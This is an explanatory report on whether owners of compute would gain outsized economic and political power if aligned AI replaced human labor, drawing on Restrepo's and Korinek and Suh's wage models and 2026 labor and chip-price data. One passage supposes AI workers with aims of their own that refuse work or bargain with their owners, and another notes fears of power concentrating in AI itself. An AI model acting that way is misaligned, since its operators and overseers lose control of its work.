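# Compute Ownership and Power When Aligned AI Replaces Human Labor

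## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI systems run on specialized chips in large data centers. People in the field call the chips, buildings and electricity together "compute", and measure it in calculations per second. If AI did most of the work that employers now pay people to do, the owners of compute would have something close to a workforce. Several economists and AI researchers think this could give them more economic and political power than any employer has had.

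The worry in this report is about AI that stays under human control, whereas most writing on the dangers of AI is about systems that escape it. *Extreme power concentration* (2026), a forum post by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, starts by supposing that researchers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI does what its operators want. The post concedes that this is "a tall ask".

The argument has four steps, each leaning on the one before:

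1. If AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, then an operator who has an AI able to do a piece of work needs only to give the order.
2. If AI systems are able to do nearly all paid work, that operator can get by without employees.
3. If running AI takes compute, and compute is limited, then the amount of work the operator can order depends on how much compute the operator has.
4. So whoever controls compute commands labor, along with the income and the power that labor brings.

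As of December 2026, the first two conditions are only partly met. Developers' methods for aligning their models are imperfect, and people still do most paid work. Anyone who expects either condition to remain only partly met can reject the fourth step without considering ownership.

### A million chips

Suppose a company owns a million Nvidia H100s, the chip the industry uses as a standard measure of computing power, and each can run one AI worker as productive as a person. The company could assign 600,000 of these workers to write software for sale, 300,000 to design its next data center, and 100,000 to prepare lawsuits and lobby legislators, then reassign them the next day. An employer with a million human workers has much the same formal authority, but has to find, pay and keep them. Some will resign or strike, and a few will talk to reporters.

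One worker per chip is probably a cautious guess. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated how many such workers OpenAI's chips could run. OpenAI was then serving its models to customers on chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, which Epoch AI estimated produced some 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinks perhaps 240,000 tokens' worth in eight hours, which would make the chips equal to 80 million people. But OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the count to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

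At that rate, a million chips would equal roughly 15 million workers, with an interval from about 830,000 to more than 600 million. That interval is too wide for anyone to rely heavily on the estimate. The estimate also covers only tasks that AI could already do in 2025, so it measures capacity and is weak evidence of how many jobs were at risk. Still, even one worker per chip, which is near the bottom of the range, would give a million workers, nearly half the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer.

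*Counting AGIs*, another forum post, gives the general form of the calculation: the number of AI workers equals the available compute divided by the compute each one needs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) This expresses the third step of the argument as arithmetic, since doubling the chips doubles the number of workers if nothing else changes. A hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

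Now suppose that the AI workers have aims of their own. The company still legally owns the chips and pays for the electricity, but the AIs produce lawsuits and software only if they want to. They might work in exchange for something, in which case the company has to bargain with them as an ordinary employer does with its staff. If they refuse to work at all, a million chips only cost the company money. Owning the machines gives the company command of the labor only if the AIs are aligned, so every improvement in alignment gives the owner more power.

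### Aligned with whom

That conclusion depends on a narrow sense of "aligned". The usual source is *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which defines an AI A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano meant this as a statement about motives, so an AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Knowing more about H's preferences would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned.

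The first step of the argument depends on an AI that tries to do what its operator wants and also nearly always succeeds. In this report, "aligned AI" therefore means AI that reliably does what its legitimate operator intends.

Neither version requires the operator's wishes to be good for anyone else. An AI loyal to society at large, by contrast, might refuse some of its owner's orders. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues that it matters which kind of alignment engineers invent first. If they first learn to align AI with individual operators, those operators gain power, their advantages compound, and they have a reason to hold back methods of aligning AI with everyone, since those methods would take away what they had gained.

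*The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who is building the systems, mostly for-profit companies. One reader replied that anyone with the technical ability to make an AI serve one person could also make it serve humanity, so the structures around AI projects will determine which happens. Others in the same discussion thought that serving humanity would be easier, because common human values are better documented than one person's wishes. If either view is right, the technology doesn't settle whom an AI serves, and the people who control the machines get to choose. That makes the question of who owns them more pressing.

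### Compute, capital, labor share and rent

The economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), defines compute as the number of computations an economy can perform per unit of time with the chips and data centers it has. Since chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

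According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, chipmakers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The company with a million H100s would have had about 6% of the 16 million.

Capital is everything productive apart from labor. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) gives the example of a barber shop's chair and scissors. Compute is an unusual kind of capital because, unlike a chair that earns nothing without a barber, a chip running a sufficiently capable AI can earn income without a human worker.

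The labor share is the fraction of national income that pays for human work, and the rest is the capital share. *Extreme power concentration* puts the current labor share at about 55%, meaning that workers receive about $55 of every $100 of income. Trammell and Patel put the capital share in rich countries at 20 to 40% historically, which implies a higher labor share of 60 to 80%. Estimates depend heavily on how statisticians treat the self-employed.

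The labor share can fall without wages falling, a distinction that Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) makes. If the country's income doubles from $100 to $200 while total pay rises from $55 to $60, workers are better off even though their share falls from 55% to 30%.

The difference between a normal return and rent matters for taxes. A normal return is the minimum an investor must expect to earn before investing, and rent is any income above that. Suppose investors will build a $1 billion data center only if they expect it to earn at least $80 million a year after costs, and it earns $200 million. The normal return is $80 million and the rent is $120 million. A government could tax away much of that $120 million and the investors would still have been willing to build.

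The word "expected" matters because high profits at a company that took a large risk may contain less rent than they seem to. If half of all such projects only broke even, the successful ones would have to earn $160 million for the gamble to be worth taking, so only $40 million of the $200 million would be rent.

Land is the textbook case of rent, and OpenAI head Sam Altman uses it in "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021). A plot gains value because other people build a train line and open restaurants nearby. The landowner did none of that work, and the land would have been there anyway.

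### Owning, renting and controlling the model

Renting a chip means paying to use it, which is unrelated to rent in the economist's sense. Chip rental complicates the fourth step because the company that owns compute is often not the one that uses it.

The biggest owners of AI compute include the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Even so, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks OpenAI first among AI developers in compute used at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and puts Anthropic at about 1.2 million. Google owns an enormous fleet, but its AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses only part of it because Google leases much of the fleet to outsiders or puts it to other uses. Some companies also rent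 compute to their rivals. SpaceX, which develops AI itself, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

The tenant and its customers command the AI workers on a rented chip day to day. The tenant decides what to run and whom to serve, and its customers give instructions within the limits it sets. The owner collects a fee. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips for years. An owner who disliked what OpenAI was doing would have limited means of objecting until the contract came up for renewal, when the owner's position would be much stronger. An owner who sells AI labor to all comers therefore has income and the option of taking the capacity back later, but less control than the company in the example, which gave the orders itself.

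The third form of control is control of the model, the trained program that does the work. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds them can run copies on any suitable hardware. Neither a developer without chips nor a chip owner without a good model can produce AI labor. Restrepo draws the same distinction, calling AGI the recipe and compute the input.

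Between model developers and chip owners, whichever is harder to replace has the upper hand. If one developer's model were far ahead and chips were plentiful, the developer could set the terms. If many good models existed and chips were short, the chip owners could. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the second situation more likely. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post from a staff member of the AI safety organization BlueDot Impact, concludes that open release would give dominance to whoever has the most compute instead of whoever built the model. This limits how much open models can reduce the concentration of power, since people who get the weights for free still need compute to run them.

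### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates today's AI. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published in IZA World of Labor in 2015, the labor economist Richard Freeman proposed a thought experiment about a robot that can do your job and earn what you earn. If you own the robot, you keep your income and have your days free, but if someone else owns the same robot, they collect your old pay while you look for worse-paid work. Freeman concluded that workers needed to own part of the capital that replaces them.

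Altman's 2021 essay applied the idea to AI. "Even more power will shift from labor to capital", Altman wrote, predicting that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. He expected companies and land to be the two great sources of wealth, and did not yet focus on compute. Fortune (2026) later reported him saying that capitalism has depended on at least something of a power balance between labor and capital.

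In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, shifted attention from income to leverage in the essay "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI". Laine argued that money has always been a clumsy way to get results, because talented people are hard to find and harder to buy. AI talent can be copied, so anyone with enough hardware can have as much of it as they like. Most people would then lose their bargaining power, which comes from doing work that others need. Laine did not think a guaranteed income would solve this problem. *Alignment is not all you need*, which recommends the essay, asks what incentive would remain to keep paying people who offer nothing in return.

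Formal economic work followed in 2025. *GATE*, a model published that March, links investment in AI to the stock of compute, and links that stock to the share of tasks that AI can take over and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. In Restrepo's paper, which appeared four months later, income from production goes to those who own or control computational resources.

Some people accept the technical premises but not the conclusion. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that more computing brings more intelligence and expects AI to become far more intelligent than people. Barak also fears that power will concentrate by default, in a few companies or in the AI itself. But Barak thinks none of this determines who will rule, because legislators, institutions and ordinary people can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual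 freedom. The essay's precedent is the 1970s, when hobbyists in California took a technology that had belonged to large corporations and helped turn it into the personal computer. Barak acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since personal computers spread because they became small and cheap, while AI systems are moving into ever larger data centers.

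## How income moves from workers to compute

Economists have studied how AI would affect incomes more closely than how it would affect power. The most complete treatment is Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, which models wages once AI can do all the work people do. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, but their share of total income would shrink toward zero.

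### The work equation

Restrepo starts by counting how much of each kind of work an economy does:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the total amount of one kind of work, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute firms assign to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to match one courier. A city with 100 couriers and 5,000 units of compute running delivery robots gets 100 + 5,000/10 = 600 couriers' worth of deliveries.

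Until someone finds a way to automate a kind of work, its α is infinite and compute contributes nothing to it. Restrepo assumes that α eventually falls to a finite number for every kind of work, and that compute keeps growing without limit. The first assumption covers physical jobs, since Q can include the energy that computers use to run machines. It also covers jobs that seem to need a human touch, such as therapy, which the model treats as work with a high but finite α. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing warmth, and asks whether anyone would really refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine had made it.

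The model divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work. Bottleneck work is essential to continued economic growth. If the amount of it stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. It probably includes producing energy, growing food and doing science. Accessory work, which the later version of the paper calls "supplementary", can stay at the same level forever without becoming hugely expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of academic economists as examples.

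### From multiplying to adding

As long as some bottleneck work still needs people, compute and labor each make the other more productive. Suppose output is the square root of the product of compute and workers, so that 100 units of compute and 100 workers produce 100. If half the workers leave, output falls to 71. If compute quadruples instead, output doubles to 200, and workers still receive half of it because the extra compute makes each worker more productive.

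Once AI can do all the bottleneck work and there is enough compute, firms put some compute into every bottleneck task. A person who does one of these tasks then frees the compute that would otherwise have done it, so the person is worth exactly that much compute. Output becomes a sum:

Y = A × (Q + human compute)

A is the output from one more unit of compute, and human compute is the number of workers times the compute needed to replace each one. Accessory work that firms leave to people adds a limited amount more. If A is 1 and replacing each worker takes one unit of compute, then 10,000 units of compute and 100 workers produce 10,100 units of output. If half the workers leave, output falls by about 0.5%, which explains the paper's title. If compute quadruples instead, output rises to 40,100 and the workers still get 100 in total.

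Each worker's pay settles at the compute-equivalent wage, the value of the compute needed to do the job. If it takes two chips to match a bookkeeper and a chip rents for $3 an hour, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $6 an hour. People in accessory jobs that firms have not automated earn less than this ceiling, because firms would otherwise automate the jobs. So these jobs can last, but their pay can't rise forever.

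Labor's share of income therefore cannot exceed human compute divided by all compute, human and artificial. Population limits human compute, while total compute keeps growing.

### Why the threshold is one

Economists usually discuss income shares using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If compute doubles while the workforce stays the same, compute becomes cheaper relative to labor. Its share of income rises only if its relative price falls by less than half.

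If compute doubles and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2, the relative price of compute falls by about 29%, so its income rises by 41% relative to that of labor. With an elasticity of 1, the price halves, which offsets the doubling and leaves income shares unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by three quarters, so compute's income relative to labor's halves. In general, multiplying compute by k multiplies its relative income by k^(1 − 1/σ), where σ is the elasticity. The exponent changes sign at σ = 1. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are gross substitutes, meaning that more of one lowers the income share of the other.

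The threshold of one applies to workers' share of income, not to their wages. *The Future of Work and Capital* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) sets out the cases below, at and above one, then concludes that wages fall to zero as AI capital accumulates. That doesn't follow from the paper's own wage formula, in which more AI capital raises wages, or leaves them unchanged if AI and people are perfect substitutes, even as workers' share of income goes to zero.

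Wages can fall in models with more inputs, but the threshold differs. In Wabenga Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), firms use physical capital as well as AI and labor, and better AI raises wages unless the elasticity between labor and AI is well above the usual estimates.

Those estimates should probably give workers little comfort if Restrepo's assumptions hold. The estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work. In Restrepo's final state, a unit of compute and a unit of human compute do the same job, so the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite. This is true even if the tasks are strong complements, as growing food and transporting it are.

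### Why comparative advantage does not save the share

Many economists would reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the better country gains most by concentrating on the goods where its lead is largest. If AI is like a very productive country, people should still have work in the areas where AI's lead is smallest.

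Suppose again that it takes 10 units of compute to match a person at deliveries, but only 2 to match a person at writing reports. People should deliver parcels, since each person then saves 10 units of compute instead of 2. Ricardo's argument holds so far, and people have jobs.

If compute grows a hundredfold and all of it goes into reports, the economy has a hundred times as many reports and the same number of deliveries. If both are bottlenecks, another report is soon worth very little and another delivery is worth a lot, so the owners of compute start moving it into deliveries too. Once AI is delivering parcels alongside people, a courier can't earn more than the value of 10 units of compute. A single courier would receive about 1% of all income in an economy with 1,000 units of compute, but about 0.001% in one with a million units, for the same job and the same pay.

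Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory never required both countries to specialize. In this comparison, people would be a small country trading with a large one. The large country may go on making both goods, and its costs then set the prices for both.

### Why total wages would not fall

To prove that workers as a group don't lose, Restrepo imagines a place without AI. In the first version of the proof, 1% of workers move there and produce things the old way. Restrepo assumes that an economy 1% of the size makes 1% of the output, so they produce 1% of what everyone made before AI. The rest of the economy loses what those workers were adding to its output, which in a competitive market equals their wages.

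If the 1% could produce more in the AI-free place than they earn outside it, moving them there would raise total output. But competitive markets, by assumption, already maximize output, so the workers must already earn at least as much as they could produce without AI.

This protects the total wage bill but not any particular person's wage, so a translator's pay could collapse while a nurse's rose. It also doesn't mean that wages would grow. In the basic model, they level off once AI has taken over the bottlenecks, however fast the economy expands.

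Workers do better in a version of Restrepo's model where AI does science. New knowledge makes every unit of compute more productive, including human compute, so wages rise with it. If compute grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output would grow by about 30% and wages by about 10%. Labor's share of income would still fall toward zero, but pay would double every seven years, so few workers would think automation had harmed them.

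### When wages do fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a more pessimistic result with a similar model. They rank tasks by how much computation each needs, and assume people can do any task and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. "Capital" here means all machines, including compute.

Wages first rise with automation and then fall. In one example with 10 units of capital for every unit of labor, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or 91%. That fraction equals capital's share of the economy's total capacity to work. If machines can do more than that, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage is only what a machine earns. Strong complementarity between tasks makes the early rise last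 longer and the fall steeper, but doesn't prevent the fall.

In the baseline simulation, machines take over every task within 20 years, and wages collapse before the takeover is complete. In a faster version that takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output keeps growing throughout, eventually by 18% a year.

The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model can be consistent with Restrepo's proof partly because the model gives the same wages with full automation as with none, so the collapse only returns wages to where they would have been without machines. But the simulation's starting point is meant to resemble today's economy, with machines already doing 61% of tasks. With those starting values, the wage formula gives an initial wage of about 1.40, so the fall to 0.50 is a loss of nearly two thirds.

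Restrepo's comparison economy has no compute or other machines, so workers could leave for an economy without AI and keep everything they had before. Workers in Korinek and Suh's starting economy would need to take machines with them. By the end, those machines cost about three times as much to rent as they did at the start, and workers who left and rented them would be worse off than if they had stayed. Restrepo's result is correct for the economy it describes, but it is weak evidence that today's wages are safe.

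Land causes the same problem, and nobody can build more of it. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input to their model and give it 10% of income in one simulation. Suppose machines expand the total workforce to a thousand times its original size, on the same amount of land. Output rises about 500-fold, but each worker, human or machine, has a thousandth as much land, and wages halve. If human workers originally earned 90 and landowners 10, they end up with about 45 and 5,000. The AI-free place no longer protects anyone, because its farmers would have to outbid data centers for land.

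Restrepo accepts this, but notes that wages and land income together would still rise, as they do here, from 100 to about 5,050. Restrepo finds this reassuring because people own the land as well as their labor. That is true of people as a whole, but a renter who owns no land would not receive any of the land income. Restrepo also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would reduce the effect.

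### If some work always needs people

Korinek and Suh's model also has an optimistic case, which requires that there always be some tasks machines can't yet do. Wages then depend on whether automation makes labor less scarce faster than investment makes capital more plentiful. With their numbers, wages grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, labor's share of income approaches 100%, because the few tasks left to people limit the output of the whole economy. If the model includes a fixed input such as land, wages eventually fall to the minimum return that investors will accept on capital.

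Some tasks might always need people because society wants people to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. This is probably the most serious challenge to Restrepo's first assumption, since society's preference for people could remain however much compute firms spend on imitating them. But Korinek and Suh doubt that all of these jobs would last. If AI judges were plainly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending defendants to a human judge.

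A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would do nothing until about year 14, then start holding automation back. Wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

Workers could lose most of their share of income even if compute earns more than other capital only for a short time. Korinek and Suh expect very high returns on compute while chips are scarce, which leads investors to build more until compute earns the same return as other capital, such as factories. The share workers lose would then go to capital in general.

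### Two ways of getting there

How painful the change is depends on whether a shortage of chips or of ideas is holding automation back. When chips are the constraint, AI can already do a task, but the compute is more valuable elsewhere. Within each occupation, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers move gradually to the remaining tasks, and total wages rise throughout the transition. For example, a paralegal might search records, draft contracts and deal with clients. The paralegal's pay dips as AI takes over the searching, recovers as the paralegal moves into the other two tasks, and finally settles smoothly at the compute-equivalent wage.

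When compute is plentiful and firms lack only ideas, they automate a task as soon as someone finds a method that works. The paralegal may earn high pay for years if dealing with clients proves hard to automate, because firms badly need the work and only people can do it. When someone finds a way to automate it, pay drops at once to the compute-equivalent level. Total wages can also drop suddenly during the transition, though never below where they started. Restrepo notes that luck largely determines which workers get the high pay in the meantime, and sees a case for helping workers share the risk.

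### How much of the world's compute is human

Which transition is more likely depends partly on how much compute exists relative to the human work it would replace. Restrepo puts the world's total compute at 10^21 operations per second, but that figure comes from a 2023 estimate, and chipmakers have sold many chips since.

By this report's own calculation, AI compute is at most about 0.25% of the human total. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can each perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, or about 2 × 10^22 in total. If matching one person takes between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, the range Restrepo uses for human compute, then matching 8 billion people takes between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27.

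The table extends the calculation to lower requirements and gives labor's maximum share under Restrepo's formula if AI could do every job.

| Operations per second to match one person | AI compute relative to the human total | Ceiling on labor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.00025% | almost 100% |
| 10^16 | 0.025% | 99.98% |
| 10^15 | 0.25% | 99.8% |
| 10^14 | 2.5% | 98% |
| 10^13 | 25% | 80% |
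| 10^12 | 250% | 29% |

On any of the brain estimates, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could replace very few people, and firms would have to wait for more. Compute would have to grow 400-fold to match the human total on the lowest estimate and 400,000-fold on the highest. If it doubled every year, that would take about 9 years on the lowest estimate and 19 on the highest, so a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by only a decade.

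Falling compute per task could bring the date much closer. Brain estimates are only a stand-in for α, since an AI does not have to work like a brain to do the same work. Epoch AI's estimate in the previous section, 7 million workers on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, implies roughly 7 × 10^13 operations per second for each worker. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents would match about 290 million people, or 3.6% of the world's population, at the tasks AI could do in 2025. Across Epoch AI's interval, that figure ranges from 17 million people to more than the world's population.

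If α, the compute needed to replace a worker, falls equally for all work, labor's share of income falls but wages don't. After a tenfold improvement, replacing a worker takes a tenth of the compute, but each unit of compute produces ten times as much, so the cost of replacing the worker doesn't change. If α falls for only one occupation, what compute can earn elsewhere barely changes, so those workers cost less to replace and the ceiling on their pay falls almost as fast as α. A breakthrough in bookkeeping therefore threatens bookkeepers' pay more than a general improvement in AI does.

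### What the labor market looked like in 2026

Labor's share of US income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That is the lowest share in a series that goes back to 1947, and it is down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

Most of the fall in the US labor share happened before generative AI existed. The share was between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). AI can therefore explain at most a few percentage points of the fall, and it may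 not explain even those, since the economist Gregory Daco says in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) that the productivity gains so far predate AI. A falling labor share also doesn't show that the money is going to compute, because higher profits in any industry would have the same effect.

Real hourly compensation was nearly flat over the four quarters to mid-2026, falling 0.1%, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the same agency's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Workers were producing more per hour without earning more, which lowers labor's share of income whether or not AI is involved.

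The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

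Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from employers hiring fewer young people. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or growing in those where people mostly use AI to help them work.

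Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. Economists at Google, for example, blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They also acknowledge that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

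Other researchers have also found little effect overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 2025 results by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues as evidence that jobs exposed to AI have not seen widespread losses. The evidence on young workers is less reassuring. According to a review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other studies have found similar declines in hiring in the US and the UK.

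These findings are evidence about the early stages of automation and don't test Restrepo's long-run claim, which is about an economy where AI can do all bottleneck work. In Restrepo's model, automation lowers pay in the affected occupations until workers move elsewhere, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no change in base pay. Employers seem to be adjusting by not hiring, perhaps because cutting the pay of existing staff is harder than leaving a vacancy open. If that continues, the first people to lose income to compute will be those who were not hired, and most of their loss won't show up in wage statistics.

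## Whether compute is what stays scarce

In the third step of the argument, compute limits how much work an operator can order from AI. But chips come from factories, and when a factory product sells for a high price, someone usually builds another factory. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects this to happen with chips. An Nvidia GB200 cost about $60,000 when the paper appeared, partly because few plants could make one, and Korinek was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. Compute would then earn only a normal return, and the rents would go to the owners of resources whose supply nobody can expand quickly.

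Compute matters more than other wealth only if it is hard to get. If chips were cheap, a million of them would still do the work of a million people, but anyone with enough money could buy as many. Owning compute would then give no more power than owning anything else worth the same amount.

### What an hour of computing pays for

Suppose a cloud company pays $40,000 to buy and install a chip, keeps it for five years and needs a 10% return. If customers use the chip 7,000 hours a year, the company has to charge about $1.50 an hour to recover its investment and earn that return, plus perhaps 30 cents for electricity and staff. Anything above $1.80 is rent in the economist's sense. If the going price is $2.74, the company makes 94 cents an hour in rent, and other companies have a reason to build data centers until the price falls.

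Even an hourly price of $1.80 may include a rent. If the chipmaker spent $10,000 making the chip and sold it for $30,000, its $20,000 margin was half of the $40,000 and adds about 75 cents to the hourly price. Some of that margin pays for designing the chip, and the rest is rent. Rival chipmakers could compete the rent away, but if they all used the same factory, the factory might then raise its own prices. Competition at one stage of the supply chain tends to move the rent to the stage with the fewest competitors.

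EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The two figures come from different data, so the gap doesn't show that renters got a discount.

Rental prices for AI chips mostly rose during 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that hourly prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. In early September, the trading platform Ornn priced the H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The H100 dates from 2022, and old chips normally get cheaper when better ones arrive. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To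 21%* (Scott, 2026).

Each of these figures is weak evidence on its own. Ornn's price, for example, moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within a single month. Together they suggest that demand was growing faster than supply, even though the world's stock of AI compute had tripled in 2025. This is consistent with Korinek's argument, since high prices are supposed to attract builders, and they have. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The important question is whether prices fall once the builders have finished, which depends on what the builders run short of.

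### Chip factories and electricity

TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a shortage can last for years after demand jumps. ASML's monopoly could last longer, because a rival would have to reproduce decades of engineering.

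TSMC and ASML decide how fast compute can grow. They can't switch off chips that are already running, but this limits their power less than it seems to. If the stock of compute triples in a year, two thirds of it is new by the end of that year, and a company that couldn't buy any of the new compute would lose two thirds of its share of the total.

Electricity suppliers do have leverage over chips that are already running, but at current prices they take little of the income. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each H100-equivalent costs about 9 cents an hour, roughly 3% of the October rental price.

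Because electricity is such a small part of a data center's cost, the data center can outbid almost any other customer for it. For the same reason, if chips were plentiful and grid connections were scarce, whoever controlled a connected site could charge many times the usual price of electricity before a chip's owner would do better to turn the chip off. The rent would go to power companies and site owners, and regulators who approve connections would have a say in who could run AI at all.

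This shortage is probably temporary. Companies can build power plants next to their data centers, or put them where electricity is available. But plants and transmission lines take years to plan and build, and AI companies want to grow several-fold every year, so the shortage could last through the period when the most power is at stake.

### Robots, data and land

Restrepo's model includes the energy that runs machines as part of compute, but mostly leaves out where the machines come from. If AI could do all the thinking in an economy and there were few robots, physical work would be the bottleneck. Robot makers would earn high profits, and manual workers such as plumbers would be well paid. Korinek expects robots to be expensive at first and then get cheaper, as chips do, and thinks robots that can do any human task are probably more than five years away. AI may shorten that time by helping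 to design them. Until they arrive, people who work with their hands would keep some of the bargaining power that office workers had lost.

Data is scarce, even though it costs almost nothing to copy, because some of it is private and some was never written down. Hospital staff, for example, know things about running their wards that no textbook records. Korinek accepts that machines will need practice to pick up this kind of implicit knowledge, and that they may take longer in small trades such as restoring antique clocks. But once a machine has learned a skill, every copy of it can have that skill, so an owner of such knowledge may be able to sell it for a high price only once. AI developers can also use compute to generate synthetic training data, which makes it harder to charge for real data.

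Land, energy and minerals would stay scarce longest. Korinek argues that land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution. The population grew until another worker produced only enough to survive on, and land was by far the most valuable thing to own. In a fully automated economy, chips and robots could likewise multiply until another one produced only enough to cover its cost, and the owners of land, energy and minerals would collect the rents.

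Even these limits can loosen. People have saved land by building skyscrapers, and Korinek mentions fusion power as a way to get more energy. The limits also matter only once compute is far more plentiful than it is now, because an economy that is short of chips won't run out of land to put them on. If land did become the scarce input, its owners would get the income without directly commanding any AI workers, although they could use the money to rent some.

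### More work from each chip

A better algorithm helps every owner of chips in proportion to how many they have. If a company owns 6% of the world's compute and everyone's chips become twice as productive, it can do twice as much work but still does 6% of the total. It therefore gains no advantage in a contest decided by the volume of work, such as a lawsuit between two companies. But a better algorithm also reduces the number of chips needed for a particular job. If designing a drug takes 1,000 chips and a university has 600, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the university design drugs.

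According to a headline in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work, unless owners moved chips from other uses to running agents.

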